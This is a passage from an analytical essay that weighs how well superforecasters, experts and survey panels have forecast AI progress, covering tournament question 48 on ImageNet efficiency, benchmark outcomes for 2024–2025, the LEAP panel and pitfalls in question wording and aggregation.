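The wording of a question also made a large difference. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 21 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the survey, they gave only a 13 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, although the tournament figure comes from about 30 people and the survey figure from 78. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy and involved no team discussion, unlike the tournament, so its answers probably reflect less thought. The difference in who answered also weakens the comparison with the models, because only about 30 of the 78 survey respondents had forecast the models' inputs.

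The best explanation for most of the gap between 13 per cent and the models' results seems to be that the forecasters rejected the models. Hadshar thinks, based on what they wrote during the tournament, that they would probably not have accepted the models' assumptions, and they were never required to. The contradictions are real, but most are much smaller than a factor of 9 or 14. They are a better reason to doubt the exact figure of 3.75 per cent than to think that superforecasters actually agreed with the models.

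The low probability they gave is also poor evidence of their views on algorithmic progress. Someone could expect efficiency to double every year and still answer 3.75 per cent, because they doubted that current methods could ever produce such a system or that the world economy could grow so fast.

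## How accurate forecasts of AI progress have been

The tournament's forecasts for the end of 2024 can now be compared with what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, released in September 2025, does this for the 38 questions that had known answers by the middle of that year. The questions cover bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons, AI benchmarks and "other AI progress indicators". Question 48, on ImageNet training efficiency, might belong to the last group, but the institute's summary gives no outcome for it, and it is unclear whether anyone has scored it.

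### What a score for question 48 would mean

If judges used OpenAI's leaderboard, and nobody has added a better network to it since 2019, the correct answer for 2024 would still be 44. Team 340's extrapolation to 382 would be almost nine times too high, and the correctly dated trend, which gives about 900, would be 20 times too high. The best scores would go to participants who expected researchers to abandon the measure, whatever they thought about algorithms. Judges could instead look for the most efficient network that existed by the end of 2024, but they would have to retrain the candidates, as Hernandez and Brown did. The answer could then be well above 44.

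Researchers kept speeding up ImageNet training. One newer method, which starts with simplified versions of the pictures, cut the training time of several widely used networks by a factor of 1.5 to 3 without loss of accuracy. In a competition between training algorithms on eight tasks, including ImageNet, the winner was about 28 per cent faster on average than a strong existing method. But these results concern the time it takes to train modern networks to modern levels of accuracy, not the number of operations needed to match AlexNet. If the threefold saving applied in full to EfficientNet-b0, the reduction in operations would rise from a factor of 44 to 132, which is one doubling every three and a half years since May 2019. It might not apply in full, because EfficientNet-b0 already needed only four passes through the data, though combining several such methods might save more than one alone.

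### AI questions in the tournament

The institute does have results for four other AI questions from 2022. Three concern benchmarks: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth concerns a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that AI systems reached in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

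| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

An outcome with a 20 per cent chance should happen a fifth of the time, so no single figure in the experts' column is strong evidence of poor forecasting. Four such outcomes together are stronger evidence. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But one unexpectedly good generation of language models could raise all four results at once. In the extreme case, where the olympiad result guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would be 8.6 per cent for the experts and 2.3 per cent for the superforecasters. For each group, the actual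 figure lies somewhere between these two cases.

The experts gave these outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been 0.32 million and the experts' 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but only AI progressed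 quickly. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect general optimism about technology, particularly as few of those who answered the computing questions specialised in AI.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than predicting no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extending the current trend. The superforecasters' median forecast of the growth rate for ImageNet efficiency was about a fifth below the AlexNet trend, and there is no evidence in this record that such adjustments usually improve on the trend.

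### The cost of the largest training run

In Question 46, participants forecast how much developers would spend on computing for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The median was $35 million among superforecasters and $65 million among experts, although the experts' figure is $60 million in Hadshar's model inputs. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that training GPT-4 seems to have cost about $60 million, although that estimate is very uncertain. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, four and a half months after the tournament closed, so it had probably spent most of that money before participants gave their final answers. If so, the superforecasters' median for a date two years away was less than OpenAI had already spent.

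Participants could hardly have known this, because OpenAI had not announced the model. Still, it shows that an outdated starting value can spoil a forecast even when the assumed growth rate is reasonable. The gap between $35 million and $60 million is a factor of 1.7, or 0.23 OOM, which is as much as efficiency gained in an average year of the AlexNet record. The final error was probably larger, since it also includes any growth in spending between GPT-4's training and the end of 2024.

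Errors in benchmark forecasts don't necessarily reflect errors about algorithmic progress, because scores also rise when developers spend more on training and when chips improve. In 2022, someone could have predicted algorithmic efficiency perfectly and still have greatly underestimated scores on the MATH benchmark because they expected smaller training runs than developers carried out.

Reasoning models complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2 to 24 per cent. These models do more computation each time someone uses them, so their scores can rise without training becoming more efficient. Scores can also rise because companies train for well-known benchmarks. The poor forecasts are therefore a good reason to expect faster AI progress than the tournament's participants did, but a weaker reason to raise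 their forecasts of algorithmic efficiency. They are barely relevant to question 48, because the AlexNet target was already close to its limits.

### Earlier contests on the same benchmarks

Forecasters had already underestimated progress on MATH once. In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional superforecasters predicted future scores on MATH and MMLU. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), they expected the best model to score 12.7 per cent on MATH by June 2022, and many thought a score above 20 per cent extremely unlikely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt as saying that the actual result fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The contest ended in the month the tournament began, so tournament participants could have learned from it.

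Steinhardt also forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2023. The best score on MATH was 69.6 per cent, at the 41st percentile of the forecast, so Steinhardt had given a 41 per cent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result, 86.4 per cent, fell at the 66th percentile. Both are close to the middle, as expected of a well-calibrated forecaster, but two results from one person are weak evidence of calibration.

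Reviewers disagree about which group did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* ranks the superforecasters on the forecasting platform Hypermind as least accurate, and Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, as most accurate. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The reviewers may mean different people by "experts", since AI researchers who enter forecasting contests are not typical of those who answer surveys.

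### One-year forecasts for 2025

Forecasts made closer to the event have been more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025. Most of these forecasters found the survey through the newsletter or social media posts of its organiser, AI Digest. About 73 per cent reported some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

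| Benchmark | Best score at first | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | No change listed | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | No change listed | 60% | 72.6% |
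| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The match on RE-Bench may be partly luck, because the outcome is based on Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of the seven tasks, and other models might have scored higher. A few forecasts for RE-Bench were above 1.82, the average of the tasks' theoretical maximum scores.

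These respondents forecast only one year ahead, whereas the tournament's questions were about dates more than two years away. They also chose to take part, and many already believed that AI would advance very quickly. A group like that should do well in any year of fast progress. Within the survey, people with shorter timelines made higher forecasts on the benchmarks but were no more accurate than the rest. In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk. Accuracy on one-year forecasts therefore doesn't show whose forecasts for 2050 to trust.

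The forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, have a parallel in question 48. Many respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on the test because these might draw attention to dangerous abilities. They were predicting what companies would report as well as what models could do, and they overestimated companies' reluctance to report.

The worst error was in the forecast of the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the value at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's starting value, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have led to about $22 billion. The out-of-date figure therefore accounts for roughly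 half of the error on a logarithmic scale, and unexpectedly fast growth accounts for the rest.

### The institute's expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it and what effects it will have. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP.

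In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

That result rests on a set of only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. With 15 problems, a score of 33 per cent is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 58 per cent. The experts' forecast of 14 per cent meant that the best model would solve roughly two problems. GPT-5.2 clearly exceeded that, but the difference is weaker evidence than the percentages suggest.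 The benchmark's problem set also changes over time, and later sets may be harder, although the institute will count 33 per cent as the minimum outcome.

A new model also soon reached or came close to the panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it began, the longest task that any model could complete with 80 per cent reliability took a person 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

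The experts' answer is almost what a seven-month doubling time would give. From 20 April to the end of December is 8.4 months, and

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

With a doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives 6.4 hours. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but their median is closer to the long-run trend since 2019 than to the faster pace that may have begun in 2024. Forecasters of algorithmic progress also have to choose between extrapolating from a long-run average and from a recent acceleration.

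Superforecasters were no longer the more sceptical group on every question. Their median forecast for when the 80 per cent horizon would reach eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts. A panel of 264 experts and superforecasters also rated twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The same people answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership cannot explain the increase. The low forecasts that superforecasters gave in 2022 are therefore a poor guide to what they would say now.

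Even forecasters' newer predictions have sometimes underestimated the pace of AI progress. ForecastBench compares AI systems' forecasts with those superforecasters made in 2024. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters on this test by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2033, according to *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* already reports a probable tie. Seventeen AI entries rank above the superforecasters on its preliminary table, which covers only one of the test's two types of question.

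None of the panel's headline results concerns algorithmic efficiency. The late 2025 survey was about AI research and development, but its highlights cover coding, hiring, company values and data centres. The closest recent attempt was the pilot on faster AI research, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites as a sign that experts disagree. Its questions covered effective compute as a whole and training algorithms, but it had only 18 participants.

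### Wording, and answers that mean something else

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected to a LEAP question that offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee in some homes. Respondents had no option for less progress than that. Bouchard worried that describing so much progress as slow would raise their expectations.

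Connacher Murphy, one of the survey's designers, replied that respondents had to choose only the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower. Murphy added that other questions allowed for more extreme outcomes and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. These points make the question easier to interpret, but the choice of scenarios could still have affected people's answers. The institute would have to give different sets of scenarios to randomly chosen groups to measure that effect. Murphy said the panel includes tests of framing.

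A second, clearer problem was that the institute first reported the answers as probabilities, such as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, when the question had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. A respondent who was certain that progress would be mixed, and that 23 per cent of the panel would call it rapid, would answer 23 while giving rapid progress no chance of being the panel's most common choice. Another respondent might give the same answer because they saw a 23 per cent chance that everyone would choose rapid progress and otherwise expected nobody to. The blogger titotal described the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute changed its wording in December 2025 to give the predicted share of panelists.

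The format of an answer can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent among respondents who answered with a percentage. Among those who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Murphy reasonably considers this a problem of measuring very small probabilities rather than of framing in general. Forecasts of efficiency involve large factors rather than tiny probabilities, and nobody has shown that they are as sensitive to format.

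There is some reason to suspect that the question's format had a smaller effect, though. Question 48 asked for a cumulative factor since AlexNet, and Team 337 wrote about the factor of 44 as if it were a rate. Someone who finds a factor of 23,000 absurd for 2030 might find a doubling every 16 months plausible, even though the two forecasts are nearly the same. The tournament could have tested this by asking half the participants for a factor and half for a doubling time.

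### How discussion affects the median

Participants in the tournament read each other's arguments before giving final answers. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also spread them. The formula for the error of an average shows why this matters. If each of n forecasts has an error variance of σ² and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

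About 31 superforecasters answered question 48. If the errors of 31 forecasters are uncorrelated, the average forecast has a typical error 82 per cent smaller than an individual's. If the correlation ρ is 0.5, the reduction is only 28 per cent, and adding another 300 people would hardly change it. The formula is for averages, but correlated errors limit medians in much the same way.

The errors on question 48 were probably quite strongly correlated. Participants started from the same measurement of 44, few of them specialised in AI, and teammates saw each other's calculations. If a team wrongly assumed that progress would return to the pace of Moore's law, or counted from the wrong year, its members would repeat the mistake and their agreement would make the answer look more reliable. The forecasts also closed, as *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* notes, a month before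 ChatGPT's release and before Erdil and Besiroglu published their faster rate.

### Finding the point in dispute

The forecasters' written rationales have stayed more useful than their numbers. A median of 0.19 OOM a year could come from people who expected steady progress, from a mixture of optimists and pessimists, or from people who thought nobody would measure ImageNet efficiency again, and readers can tell which only from the rationales. The rationales also show that Team 337's members disagreed mainly about whether very fast improvement could continue, a question that evidence about research inputs and scale can help settle.

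Eliciting forecasts can also expose contradictions, such as the lower probability of explosive economic growth by 2100 than by 2070. Asking people how their forecasts would change under some condition can show which future observation would bring them closer together. The pilot on faster research found that seeing AI outperform people on month-long projects would do this.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with accuracy tracked separately for each type of forecaster. Scher and the commenter on Scher's post came close to this format when they predicted how much less training compute would be needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp a year after its release. Their question specifies a model, a score and a date, so it avoids many of the problems of question 48. But their answers differ by a factor of only 1.5,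 and outsiders' estimates of training compute may not be precise enough to show who was closer.
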